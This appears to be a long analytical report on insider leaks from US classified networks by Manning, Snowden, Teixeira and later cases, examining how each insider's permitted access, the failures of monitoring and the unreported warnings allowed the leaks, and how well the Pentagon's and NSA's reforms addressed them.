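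In late May, Manning described the leaks in online chats with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had never met. Lamo informed the authorities, and the Army confined her. No network alarm had led anyone to her before Lamo's report. By then WikiLeaks had held the war logs for more than three months and had published the helicopter video.

Collins was baffled that the military had missed a quarter of a million downloads in less than two months when, she said, her credit card company could spot an odd charge almost instantly. Ferguson explained that in 2008 the Pentagon had started installing the Host Based Security System, which monitors individual computers. About 40 percent of machines in the continental United States had it at the time of the leak. Machines in the war zone did not, largely because the networks there were "cobbled together" from many different systems.

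The missing software may matter less than this suggests. In March 2011, nearly a year after the cables left Iraq, technicians were still integrating the module that would report questionable behavior, according to Takai and Ferguson. In early 2010 the system might have recorded that Manning wrote to a disc, but other people also did so for good reasons. Even without the software, evidence of the download existed while it was running, but nobody was looking at it. Investigators could reconstruct much of her activity afterward. Mundy had firewall logs to analyze, and Shaver could count connections by the day.

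Her supervisors had a simpler way to stop her, which was to file a report questioning her fitness for a clearance. Such a report could immediately suspend a soldier's clearance and end her access to classified information. Fulton testified that someone should have filed one after an incident with a sergeant in December 2009. Other soldiers had seen Manning slam down furniture and fail to respond when people called her name. A suspension that month could have prevented nearly all the copying. Ferguson told the senators that supervisors sometimes hesitate to act because they fear the problem will reflect badly on them.

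### The verdict and the dispute over harm

Manning pleaded guilty to ten lesser offenses. In July 2013 Lind convicted her of most of the remaining charges, including several under the Espionage Act, and acquitted her of the most serious, aiding the enemy. She was sentenced to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May. The Army's appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in 2018, The Washington Times (2018) reported.

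How much damage the leaks did is still disputed, and O'Brien collects the statements that follow. Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that the disclosures had harmed national security and endangered people who cooperated with the United States. In a sample of the documents, *The New York Times* had found names or identifying details of dozens of Afghan informants and others. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the Senate in August 2010 that a review had so far found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised. A year later, a Pentagon spokesman said officials knew of no Afghans harmed because the documents named them.

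Gates wrote his letter before the cables came out, so it cannot show what effect they had. Kennedy told the senators that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information. This is plausible but very hard to measure. The Pentagon's claim that the leaks put people in danger is stronger than any public evidence that someone was harmed.

### The measures of 2010 and 2011

Gates ordered two reviews on August 12, 2010, less than three weeks after WikiLeaks published the Afghan reports. The reviews found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and that the Pentagon had little ability to detect unusual behavior on its classified networks.

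The quickest remedy was to stop people from writing data to discs. Takai and Ferguson reported that by March 2011 the department had disabled this on all but about 12 percent of SIPRNet machines. The exceptions were mostly in deployed areas, like the one where Manning had worked, and were under strict controls, such as designated kiosks that required two people to operate. Where the monitoring system was in place, it reported every write and every forbidden attempt. In the United States, according to Ferguson, many agencies had blocked removable media on their machines a decade or more earlier.

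These controls would have made Manning's method much harder, though they might not have stopped the first disc, because a colleague at the kiosk could have accepted it as a backup. They also did not reduce what an analyst in her position could read.

Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, told the Senate that the State Department had cut off SIPRNet access to its cable database when it learned that publication would begin on November 28, 2010. The Army had confined Manning six months earlier, and by August State Department officials believed that WikiLeaks might release cables. During those six months, any SIPRNet user could apparently still have done what she did.

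The cables remained available on JWICS, which had a more limited distribution. This took them away from brigade analysts like Manning, but it did not by itself reduce what a single JWICS user could open. Kennedy's department was considering a more selective search page that would show only details such as a cable's subject line. Readers who needed the text would have to request it through their own agency. That would make bulk copying far harder, but it would also delay everyone else. In September 2012 the department's deputy inspector general was still criticizing its slow pace in fixing the database's weaknesses, according to Courthouse News.

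The Pentagon also planned to issue smart cards to 500,000 SIPRNet users by the end of 2012 and to require them on all the network's web servers by mid-2013. A card verifies who is requesting a page, which makes activity logs far more useful to an investigator. But it would not have kept Manning from the cables, because they were open to all intelligence analysts and the card would have identified Manning as one.

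The broadest measure was Executive Order 13587, which Obama signed on October 7, 2011. A review of possible structural reforms was already under way by the March 2011 hearing. The order required every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to name a senior official responsible for them and to set up a program against insider threats, meaning people who misuse access they legitimately have. A task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence had a year to write minimum standards, and the White House issued them in November 2012.

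The order left the agencies to decide who could open what and did not close any databases. It put the secretary of defense and the director of the NSA jointly in charge of the technical side of protecting classified networks across the government.

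## 2012 to 2013: Snowden and the reach of a system administrator

Edward Snowden began copying classified files in the summer of 2012, less than a year after Obama signed Executive Order 13587 to counter insider threats. Snowden was a contract system administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. He gave files to journalists, and the first story, published in June 2013, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

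Manning had an ordinary analyst's account, while Snowden had a privileged user's for most of the period in which he copied files.

The fullest public account of how Snowden got the files is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which was released with many passages redacted. The committee was openly hostile to Snowden and called him "a serial exaggerator and fabricator". Its staff did not interview him or his colleagues, to avoid disturbing a possible prosecution. For what the colleagues remembered, the staff relied on officials who had read reports of interviews conducted by others. The passages on his access have better support because they draw heavily on an October 2014 NSA document about his methods. But no court had tested that account when the committee wrote, because Snowden had been in Russia since June 2013.

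### Two jobs in Hawaii

Snowden moved to Hawaii at the end of March 2012 for Dell, which had employed him on intelligence contracts since 2009. Most of the NSA's staff there had just moved into a new building, but he and other technical support workers stayed in the "tunnel" at Kunia, an underground facility from the Second World War. Some of his work was moving large numbers of files between servers that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, so that other employees in Hawaii could use them.

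In late March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for Booz Allen Hamilton, another contractor. He studied foreign networks and hackers to help the NSA defend American military systems. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the new job gave him access to more documents on the NSA's networks, and he later removed many of them.

Snowden could not take the documents out from his new desk, however. The committee found that he returned after hours to his old desk, in a different NSA building a twenty-minute drive away, where his new job gave him no reason to be. The analyst's job let him read more, and his old administrator's workstation still gave him a way to take the material out. Assessing the two jobs separately would have underestimated what he could take.

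### Open pages, colleagues' drives and colleagues' credentials

Snowden started by copying in bulk with Wget, which Manning had used on the State Department cables, and a similar tool called DownThemAll. He supplied lists of page addresses and the programs fetched the pages. Manning had to bring Wget in on a disc, but at the NSA both programs were already on the classified networks because administrators needed them to move files over slow or unstable connections.

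The committee found that he downloaded everything these tools could collect, without singling out programs that affected privacy. The pages came from the NSA and from other intelligence agencies. In July 2013 the Defense Department set up the Information Review Task Force-2 to assess the damage and examine the military material in the files that did not belong to the NSA. The task force also traced the files to both NSANet and JWICS. Some of what Snowden downloaded came from an Army intelligence message system. Someone with an account at an NSA site in Hawaii could therefore open a lot of material that other organizations had stored.

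All of this was within his permitted reach. The pages opened for his account, just as the cables had opened for Manning's.

Snowden then used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives and copy what interested him. These drives are space on shared servers where each employee keeps files. He looked for files about hiring and promotion on the drives of people who were deciding whether to hire him for another job. The committee wrote that these searches exceeded the access his job required. They broke the need-to-know rule, but the drives were still within his permitted reach because the system let his own account open them. The public version of the committee's report omits the number of drives he searched.

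Snowden began to extend his reach by asking several colleagues for their security credentials. According to the committee, he wanted to use their access to get information he could not open himself, and they did not know what he was doing. One of them later lost his clearance and resigned from the NSA. Of the three leaks, Snowden's is the first in which extended reach clearly mattered.

The borrowed credentials are also evidence that the NSA's internal barriers worked to some extent. Snowden would have had no reason to ask for them if an administrator's account had given him access to everything. Some information was evidently closed to him, perhaps because it belonged to compartments he had not been admitted to. The barriers failed when a colleague who had access shared credentials with him.

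The number of files he obtained in each of these ways is not public. He probably got most of them by automatically copying open pages, since the copying could run through long lists of addresses unattended. The files he reached with colleagues' credentials may have been fewer and more sensitive, but that is a guess.

Snowden's move to Booz Allen also widened his reach. The new post came with more access, so nobody had to give him a password. A person's permitted reach can grow through a series of ordinary job changes, each of which looks reasonable to whoever approves it.

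### Why the copying raised no alarm

The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but the House Intelligence Committee found that Snowden's copying did not trigger them because his legitimate work involved moving large amounts of data between servers. Rappler reported that General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said in 2013 that no red flags had gone up.

An alert of this kind requires someone to decide how much copying is too much. Ten thousand files in a day would be very odd for a supply clerk but might be routine for someone who moves the contents of whole servers. The committee dated the first mass downloads to July 12, 2012, and Snowden flew to Hong Kong on May 19, 2013. If he copied 1.5 million files between those dates, he averaged about 4,800 a day, a quarter of the rate at which Manning copied the cables. He must have copied far more on some days than on others, but an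 alarm sensitive enough to catch the average would have gone off repeatedly for administrators doing their jobs.

At some point in 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held much more than most employees' drives and asked him what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and the colleague could not easily have checked it.

The purpose of some transfers is still in dispute. According to emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a set of critical notes on the committee's report, Snowden has said that the July 2012 downloads were part of his work and that he was moving files from Maryland to Hawaii. He may be right about some of them, even if he later used the same tools to gather files for journalists. An automatic alarm could hardly have distinguished the two purposes, because the tools, servers and user were the same.

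The leak came to light through the press. On May 15, 2013, Snowden told his supervisor at Booz Allen that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical reasons. The leave ended on Friday, May 31, and the company began looking for him the following Monday. It reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, the day the first article appeared. He identified himself as the source four days later.

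### The patch that cut off several sites

In June 2012, a few weeks before the mass downloads, Snowden installed a software patch to fix a security weakness on a group of classified servers that supported the NSA's field sites. The servers crashed, and several NSA sites lost access to the network.

The House Intelligence Committee's account does not indicate that Snowden meant to cause this. A senior technical manager emailed the administrators to ask who had installed the patch, and sarcastically scolded that person for not testing it first. Snowden replied to everyone, accused the manager of "finger-pointing" and copied in an executive several levels higher. He received a reprimand and apologized. The committee focused mainly on the quarrel, which it presented as a possible motive for the downloads that followed.

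Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, caused the crash by changing servers that other sites depended on, which interrupted their work. The manager objected to the lack of testing but did not suggest that Snowden had lacked permission to install the patch. His permitted access therefore let him disrupt systems well beyond his own building. Manning could add files to a shared folder, but nothing in her case involved this kind of power over the network.

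The incident doesn't show how much damage someone in Snowden's post could have done on purpose. The committee didn't say how many sites were affected or how long the outage lasted, and the servers may have been back within the hour. But Snowden caused the outage by accident, with software meant to improve security. Someone who wanted to do harm could have chosen the servers and the moment, or made a change that left everything running and took longer to notice than a crash. In the public version of its report, the committee does not accuse Snowden of altering any intelligence held by the NSA.

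### What the figure of 1.5 million counts

The House Intelligence Committee wrote that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from NSANet and JWICS. Intelligence chiefs had been less certain. In a 2014 interview quoted in The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014), Alexander said that nobody really knew what Snowden had taken. He said the accurate count, more than a million documents, was of "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". General Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had told Congress, "Everything that he touched, we assume that he took," according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Lie about Edward Snowden just won't die* (2014).

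Touching a file can mean several things. One of Snowden's programs may have opened it to index it. He may have copied it to his personal drive on the NSA's network, where the committee says he first saved what he gathered. Or he may have carried it out of the building on removable media. Only the last amounts to taking a file, and the officials could not count how many he took.

The journalist Charlie Savage described the 1.5 million documents as essentially the files indexed by a search program that Snowden ran across NSA servers. emptywheel's *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017), which quotes Savage, notes from a footnote in the committee's report that the count excludes 374,000 blank documents Snowden downloaded from the Army message system. Including them brings the total to almost 1.9 million, of which a fifth are blank.

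The blog emptywheel argues that Snowden must have downloaded many things he never meant to disclose, since nobody would set out to leak blank pages. That seems right, but he may still have taken those files with him, because someone who copies files without looking may also carry them away without looking. The blog also argues that Congress wanted the largest possible number to discredit Snowden and win money for the Pentagon. That may explain why officials promoted the figure, but it has no bearing on whether the count is correct.

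In The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden In New Report*, Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union, called the claim that Snowden took 1.5 million documents "nonsensical." He said the committee had vastly overestimated the theft by counting what Snowden might have had access to. Snowden suggested that the number came from an authorized program called HEARTBEAT, for which he had downloaded documents with his managers' approval. Techdirt's *Snowden Says He Purposely Left Clues For NSA* (2014) recounts that he had earlier told *Wired* he took far fewer files than the 1.7 million then reported. He also said he had left traces to help investigators separate the files he copied from those he only touched, but that the investigators had missed these traces.

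Both men have an obvious interest in a smaller number, but Alexander and Flynn, who had no wish to help Snowden, also described the count as covering what he touched. The committee presented their assumption as a finding. Wizner's objection is therefore sound, though it gives no reason to think the true number was small. Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take* quotes James Bamford, a longtime reporter on the NSA, who thought 1.5 million "probably" reflected reality. The figure was still an estimate, revised down from an earlier one.

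Alexander said in 2013 that Snowden had shared between 50,000 and 200,000 documents with reporters, according to The Gazette. If that is right, he took at least 50,000. The committee said that by August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500 files.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Almost 1.9 million | Files Snowden touched, including blank ones |
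| About 1.5 million | Files he touched, without the blank ones; officials assumed that he took them all |
| 50,000 to 200,000 | Files he gave to reporters, by Alexander's estimate |
| Fewer than 1,500 | Files that the press had published or referred to by August 2016 |

Government agencies disagreed about how many of the files to assess. The Defense Department examined all 1.5 million as a precaution. The intelligence agencies sorted them into groups and, as of May 2016, had no plan to assess any except those already in the media. The committee found this alarming. emptywheel took it as a sign that the agencies did not believe Russia or anyone else had obtained the rest. That is plausible, but the cost of reviewing more than a million documents might also explain their decision.

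The dispute over what Snowden took makes little difference to the estimate of what he could open, because any file he touched was within his reach, whether he touched it for HEARTBEAT or for a journalist. If the count of 1.5 million files is accurate, it is therefore a minimum for his reach over about ten months and two jobs, though it may include files he opened with other people's credentials. An estimate based on the published files would be too low by a factor of at least a thousand.

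The figure is also about twice the number of records that Manning copied, but documents and records are not equivalent units. The committee said the printed documents would make a pile more than three miles high, which works out at roughly thirty sheets per document. Manning's war logs were mostly short reports of single events.

### How reliable is the committee?

Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received NSA archives from Snowden, attacked the committee's work in an article for The Century Foundation. He acknowledged his own stake and had only the report's brief public summary to work from. The committee said that Snowden had only shin splints when he left Army training and had lied about having broken legs. Gellman had seen Army paperwork that recorded stress fractures in both legs. The committee also said that Snowden never earned the equivalent of a high school diploma. Gellman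 had reviewed a Maryland test record showing a score of 3550, when 2250 was needed to pass, and a numbered diploma. He judged four of the summary's six examples of dishonesty to be false and a fifth hard to believe.

The committee did not withdraw these claims in the full report, which was released later. In a footnote, it acknowledged that an associate of Snowden's said he had seen records of the diploma, but it also cited a 2006 web post in which Snowden wrote that he did not have one. The committee had two years to check and the power to ask the state of Maryland. It also got the full name of JWICS wrong.

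Most of these errors concern Snowden's past and have little to do with how his accounts worked. They are a good reason to distrust the committee when it judges his character or relies on colleagues' memories. The committee's description of the downloads and the searches of colleagues' drives comes from the NSA's forensic work, and Gellman did not challenge that part. The claim about borrowed credentials has somewhat weaker support, from an NSA briefing in July 2013 and a later NSA memorandum. The NSA had a motive to portray Snowden as a cheat who had abused his colleagues' trust, since the alternative explanation was that its own permissions had let him open nearly everything.

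### Secure the Net

On June 18, 2013, Alexander told the House Intelligence Committee that the NSA had about 1,000 system administrators with Snowden's level of authority "in certain sections", most of them contractors, The Washington Times (2013) reported. He was considering reducing their number and requiring cleared employees to pair up before opening classified documents, according to Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013).

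The NSA assembled its reforms into a program called "Secure the Net", which eventually had 40 parts. Some tightened control of computers and data, and others increased the oversight of staff. Several used a two-person rule, which requires a second authorized person to take part in a sensitive action. The House Intelligence Committee thought that fairly simple steps would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he removed. It listed automatically detecting misuse of download tools, disabling removable media for people who did not need it, and applying a two-person rule to copying files onto such media. The Pentagon had already blocked writing to discs on most SIPRNet machines by March 2011, in response to Manning, but the NSA had evidently not gone as far on its own network.

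In July 2014, more than a year after the first disclosures, the NSA had still not finished putting in two-stage controls for system administrators. The director wanted all 40 measures done by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress that it had completed 34.

Congress asked for an outside check, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported its findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors chose seven measures they considered especially important to controlling privileged users, and visited sites in Washington, Texas, Utah and North Carolina. They found that the NSA had carried out two of the measures effectively and two partly, but had not effectively carried out the other three.

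The two successes were that the NSA had divided privileged users, such as administrators, into tiers with different levels of access, and had taken privileges away from people whose tasks did not require them. This directly reduced some people's permitted reach, which the measures taken after agent.btz and Manning had mostly not changed.

The partial successes were a two-person rule for entering data centers and machine rooms, and two-stage authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the rooms. Two-stage authentication did not yet cover all the highest-risk administrators. It would have made a borrowed password much less useful, unless the colleague had also handed over whatever provided the second proof.

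The NSA had not fully installed technology to monitor privileged users and had not reduced their number. Before the reforms, it had not known how many there were. Officials told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that they had kept the count on a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. In the summer of 2013 the agency withdrew privileges from some users and made them reapply. It then reported a reduction, but the number rose steadily once people began re-enrolling. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had cut the number of its system administrators, which could still be true, since they are only one kind of privileged user.

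Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the employees authorized to move files on removable media. The list of these agents had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. In early 2014 the NSA required everyone who wanted the role to reapply. The number of applicants was lower than the number of agents officials had estimated, and the officials counted the difference as a reduction, although they could not support their estimate. The number of approved agents grew over the following year.

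The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. A senior NSA technology official told them repeatedly that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. In its formal reply, the NSA defended this as a response to an emergency and called its progress "a good news story". It added that it had to keep a large and constantly changing network running, and that no set of measures could remove the insider threat entirely. The auditors accepted both points but still thought the NSA could have done more with the three measures it had failed to carry out effectively. It is also hard to see how the agency could show that it had reduced a number without ever having known the original figure.

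Even with better planning, two-person rules would have had the same limits as the two-person kiosks introduced after Manning's leak. The rules did not change what an administrator could read alone at a desk, and they depended on the second person's judgment. Several of Snowden's colleagues gave him their credentials when he asked, and one of them might just as readily have approved a transfer he described as routine.

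Other agencies had similar gaps. According to the House committee, the CIA had not introduced multi-factor logins for ordinary or privileged users as of August 2016. WikiLeaks published the agency's hacking tools the following year.

A second audit, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), is almost entirely blacked out, but some of its recommendations are legible. The auditors told the NSA to identify every desktop computer on its network, to work out how to monitor those where it was not recording what users did, and to count and locate every separate enclave, or smaller protected network, connected to its main one. They made these recommendations in December 2017, more than four years after Snowden left Hawaii and nine years after General Chilton had been unable to find out how many computers the Pentagon owned.

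## 2022 to 2026: Teixeira, the response and later leaks

Jack Teixeira began posting classified intelligence in an online chat group in early 2022, ten years after Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programs. He was a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a state-based reserve of the Air Force. The FBI arrested him on April 13, 2023, when he was 21.

The Air Force Inspector General investigated Teixeira's unit and finished a report in August 2023, which the Air Force published that December. Much of the other evidence comes from prosecutors, who had a reason to describe his conduct at its worst because they wanted to keep him in jail until trial. But he later pleaded guilty to six counts, which leaves little dispute about the main facts.

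### Access for maintenance, and what it opened

Teixeira worked for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. His main task was to maintain and troubleshoot other members' classified workstations, according to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. The systems he looked after included JWICS. In June 2021, he qualified for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence.

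The Inspector General found that Teixeira's maintenance access also let him view the intelligence on JWICS, which he did not need for his job. The network did not separate maintaining the system from reading what was on it, so once logged in, he could search for and read reports much as an analyst would.

Teixeira's method, as described in the public evidence, was less technical than Snowden's use of an administrator's privileges to open colleagues' drives. Teixeira searched intelligence websites and opened the results. The court filings contain no mention of borrowed credentials, and he seems to have stayed entirely within his permitted access.

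Many of the limits on Teixeira's reading were written promises. In July 2021 he signed two user agreements, which prosecutors later attached to the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023). In one he promised not to "access, research, or change" any file that his job did not require. The other stated that responsibility for protecting classified information "ultimately rests with each person who uses or has access to the system", and barred users from trying to open files that network permissions had closed to them. Software can back up that ban by refusing the request, but the promise to open only what the job required depended on the user's honesty or on a colleague noticing a breach.

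The amount of material Teixeira's account could open is unknown. In December 2022 he told his chat group that he was giving them "less than half of what's available", according to a further motion the Justice Department filed in May 2023. This is weak evidence because he was showing off. He also exaggerated his job, telling the group that he did "foreign intel" when he repaired computers.

### Fourteen months of posts

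Teixeira posted on Discord, a messaging platform popular with gamers. The FBI dates his first classified posts to about February 2022, the month Russia invaded Ukraine. At first he rewrote reports as paragraphs of text. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of the documents. The Air Force Inspector General wrote that Teixeira had reportedly worried about being caught copying text at work, so he took documents home and photographed them.

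Teixeira's lawyers described his audience as a small private online community. Prosecutors replied that he had posted to several Discord groups, one with at least 150 users, and that some recipients had connected from abroad.

The network logged Teixeira's activity. On April 17, four days after the arrest, FBI agent Luke Church watched a specialist retrieve the searches Teixeira had made on a system shared by the intelligence agencies, going back to February 26, 2022. According to Church's declaration, filed with the Justice Department's first motion, Teixeira had made hundreds of searches, many about the war in Ukraine, and had opened hundreds of classified reports. On one day in July 2022, he searched for several mass shootings in the United States.

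Anyone who compared that log with his job title could have seen that they did not match. An alarm that counted documents to catch bulk copying would probably have missed him. Even if he opened 900 reports in the 411 days between the first logged search and his arrest, he averaged only about two a day, whereas Manning's software fetched 13 cables a minute.

His colleagues noticed him without using the log. The Inspector General described four occasions.

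| Date | What colleagues noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira was viewing intelligence websites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note, without checking what it contained or whether he did so; ordered him to stop; wrote a memo |
| October 2022 | At an intelligence briefing he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with apparently classified information | Ordered him again to stop; wrote a memo |
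| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a memo; gave security officials a much milder version of events |

His superiors evidently took him for an overly curious technician. According to The Debrief's *A counterintelligence nightmare*, they offered him training for an intelligence career in October, but he declined. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* reports that investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was posting anything. In December, between the second order and the fourth incident, he told his online friends that what he had shared was Top Secret and compartmented, and that he did not care what he was allowed to share.

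The leak came to light outside the government's networks. On April 6, 2023, as news outlets began to report the leak, another Discord user told Teixeira that his documents seemed to be circulating on pro-Russian channels on Telegram, another messaging service. Teixeira asked friends to delete his messages. FBI agents later found a smashed tablet, laptop and game console in the dumpster at his home.

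### Night shifts and an unwatched printer

Teixeira belonged to a three-person night crew. When the unit had no intelligence missions, the crew were the only people in a facility approved for "open storage", meaning staff could leave Top Secret material outside locked containers. They mainly monitored the heating and air conditioning and answered the phones. Maintenance rounds could leave each of them alone for hours.

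Nobody monitored what the night shift printed, and the unit had no rules for printed products. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that any member of the shift had "ample opportunity" to open JWICS sites and print large numbers of documents without detection.

The unit had paid far more attention to discs than to paper. Under one of the agreements Teixeira signed, the security office had to issue all removable media used in the secure area and check them in and out, and users had to scan them for viruses. Such rules would have hindered both agent.btz and Manning, but they did not cover printed pages carried out in a bag. Removing information on paper is slow, which limits how much one person can take, but a photograph of a printed page spreads online as easily as any other file.

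Some members of the wing also told inspectors that colleagues did not always lock classified terminals when they left their desks. Someone alone in the building could have extended their reach by using an open session to read whatever its owner could. No public evidence indicates that Teixeira did this.

### The documents and the sentences

No exact count of the documents is public. The Justice Department said Teixeira posted images of hundreds of classified documents, in addition to the text he typed. A prosecutor said at his plea hearing that he had "accessed and printed hundreds of classified documents", Good Morning America reported.

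The indictment's first count concerned a document about how a foreign adversary had compromised accounts belonging to an American company, and the second concerned military equipment for Ukraine and how it would get there, according to the Press Herald's *Massachusetts guardsman indicted on charges of disclosing classified national defense information* (2023). CBS News reported that another document discussed a foreign adversary's plot to target American forces abroad. Other documents described troop movements in the war in Ukraine. In his chats, Teixeira also claimed to cover Israel, Syria, Iran, China and both Koreas.

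Teixeira's leak contained about a thousandth as many documents as Manning's, or fewer. That difference is weak evidence of what each of them could open. Teixeira picked out reports one at a time and copied them by hand or on paper, so the size of his leak depended on his patience and his friends' interests. The range of subjects is better evidence of his reach, since none of them related to his job repairing computers on Cape Cod.

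Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024, and that November Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors had compared him with Manning and Snowden. According to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024), his lawyer, Michael Bachrach, called the comparison unfair and told reporters, "Their conduct was intentional. His was not." Teixeira had admitted to sharing the documents willfully, so Bachrach presumably meant that his client had not intended any harm.

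In March 2025 a court-martial added a dishonorable discharge to Teixeira's sentence but no more prison time. CBS News reported that he now gave a political reason for the leak, saying his punishment was worth it if he had saved one life in a "money-grabbing war". His messages from 2022 suggest a simpler motive. In November of that year he wrote that "knowing what happens more than pretty much anyone else is cool."

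### Unreported warnings or too much access?

Early accounts of the Inspector General's report emphasized different causes. Benjamin's *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (2023) put the unit's failure to report Teixeira first. Defense One's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations* presented the leak mainly as a problem of people having access to information they did not need.

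The evidence against the unit is strong. The Air Force Inspector General found that three people understood their duty to tell security officials about Teixeira and intentionally failed to do so. Unit members feared that officials might "overreact". A full report would probably have led officials to restrict his access to the systems and the building. Jason Kikta, formerly of US Cyber Command, told the television station KTVZ that Teixeira "should have been cut off at the second incident". If someone had cut off his access in September 2022, the leak would have lasted about seven months instead of fourteen, and he would probably never have posted the photographs.

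But reporting could not have prevented the leak altogether, because Teixeira had already been posting for about five months when colleagues first noticed his reading in July or August 2022. A report would also have dealt with only one technician. According to the Inspector General, anyone else on the night shift could have opened and printed the same kind of material.

The wide access probably also made people slower to report Teixeira. Some members of the unit thought that having a JWICS account allowed them to read anything on the network. The unit also encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, an effort it called "know your why". The Inspector General judged these briefings improper because they gave technicians more highly classified information than they needed and made it less clear who needed to know what.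 Someone who saw Teixeira reading an intelligence website might reasonably have wondered whether he was breaking any rule. If JWICS had blocked him from opening the page, nobody would have had to judge whether he was allowed to read it.

The unit's supervisors also had practical reasons to avoid formal action. Teixeira was on federal active duty, which put him under an administrative squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland, and his local superiors had to coordinate any punishment with it. According to a declaration attached to the Justice Department's May 2023 motion, that squadron had seven staff to administer 4,741 Guard members around the world. The Inspector General thought this might have led supervisors to write informal memos instead, though it does not excuse their withholding the memos from security officials.

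The Air Force also had a center for spotting insider threats, which was supposed to combine network monitoring with police, personnel and medical reports. It relied on units to pass concerns upward, and the full details of Teixeira's behavior apparently never reached anyone outside his squadron. His unit did not know that investigators had found some negative information during his background check.

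The Inspector General called the failure to report a direct factor in the leak and the confusion between access and need to know an indirect one. That ranking partly reflects the assignment, since the secretary of the Air Force had asked for an investigation into compliance with the rules and the unit's environment. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is outside the Air Force, runs JWICS. An investigation into how users get permissions on that network might well have called the confusion the direct factor and the failure to report the indirect one.

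The unit's silence better explains how long the leak lasted, but the network's permissions explain why a repair technician could read intelligence about Ukraine in the first place. Tighter permissions would have closed the route Teixeira used most, though he could still have repeated what he heard at the weekly briefings or picked up papers that others had left out.

### What changed after 2023

The Air Force first acted against the unit, disciplining 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, and relieving the wing's commander. It took the intelligence group at Otis off its mission as soon as investigators identified Teixeira as the source, and other organizations were still doing the group's work as of December 2023. Within 30 days of the disclosure, units throughout the service had stopped to review their security procedures and attend training.

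The U.S. Air Force also listed several lasting reforms, including better security training, clearer duties to report worrying behavior, more guidance on protecting buildings, and a proper handover of security records when someone changes assignment. Only one of the reforms, a promise to improve enforcement of need to know for electronic and paper documents, directly concerns what an account can open. The Air Force did not explain how it would do this. It said that clearance levels and need to know are "two fundamentally distinct concepts", but the written rules had already separated them long before Teixeira enlisted.

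In April 2023, the Defense Department began a 45-day review of how the military handles secret information, MeriTalk reported. The department's most ambitious technical project, zero trust, was already under way. In a zero trust network, software checks every user, device and request for data, and does not assume that someone who has logged in may see everything inside. The department published its zero trust strategy in November 2022, while Teixeira was still posting, and gave itself until the end of September 2027 to reach what it calls the target level.

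These checks on a user's identity and computer would not have stopped Teixeira, who was using his own account on an approved machine at his workplace. To block him, the software would have needed a rule that let technicians maintain JWICS but not open the reports on it. Without such rules, an agency could install all the new checks and still leave a technician's reach almost unchanged.

### Leaks since Teixeira

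Asif Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016 and had a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, according to the Justice Department. Fox News' *Former CIA analyst learns fate after pleading guilty* reports that he opened and printed two Top Secret documents on October 17, 2024. The documents were about a planned Israeli strike on Iran, and they soon appeared on Telegram.

Harici's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to three years for leaking Israel's military plans* reports that the documents came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, and that investigators traced the download to the American embassy in Cambodia, where Rahman worked. If so, a CIA analyst in Southeast Asia could open another agency's reports on the Middle East. His location alone does not suggest a reason to open them, though his duties may have given him one.

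Rahman admitted leaking more than a dozen documents and was sentenced to 37 months. To hide his activity, he deleted about 1.5 gigabytes of his work from his email and personal folder, according to The Hacker News' *Top Secret National Defense Documents* (2025). He also edited journal entries to hide his political opinions. The accounts of Manning and Snowden are almost entirely about copying, but Rahman's case shows that an insider can also destroy or change information. He seems to have done so only with his own files.

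Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, part of the government's effort to catch people who misuse their access. He had a Top Secret clearance and access to special access programs, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. In March 2025 he emailed what he believed was a friendly foreign government and offered it secrets. The email exposed him, and an FBI agent answered it. He then copied classified material by hand, which controls on discs and printers do not prevent. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that the FBI arrested him on May 29, 2025, after he left a delivery at an agreed spot, and that he pleaded guilty in August 2026.

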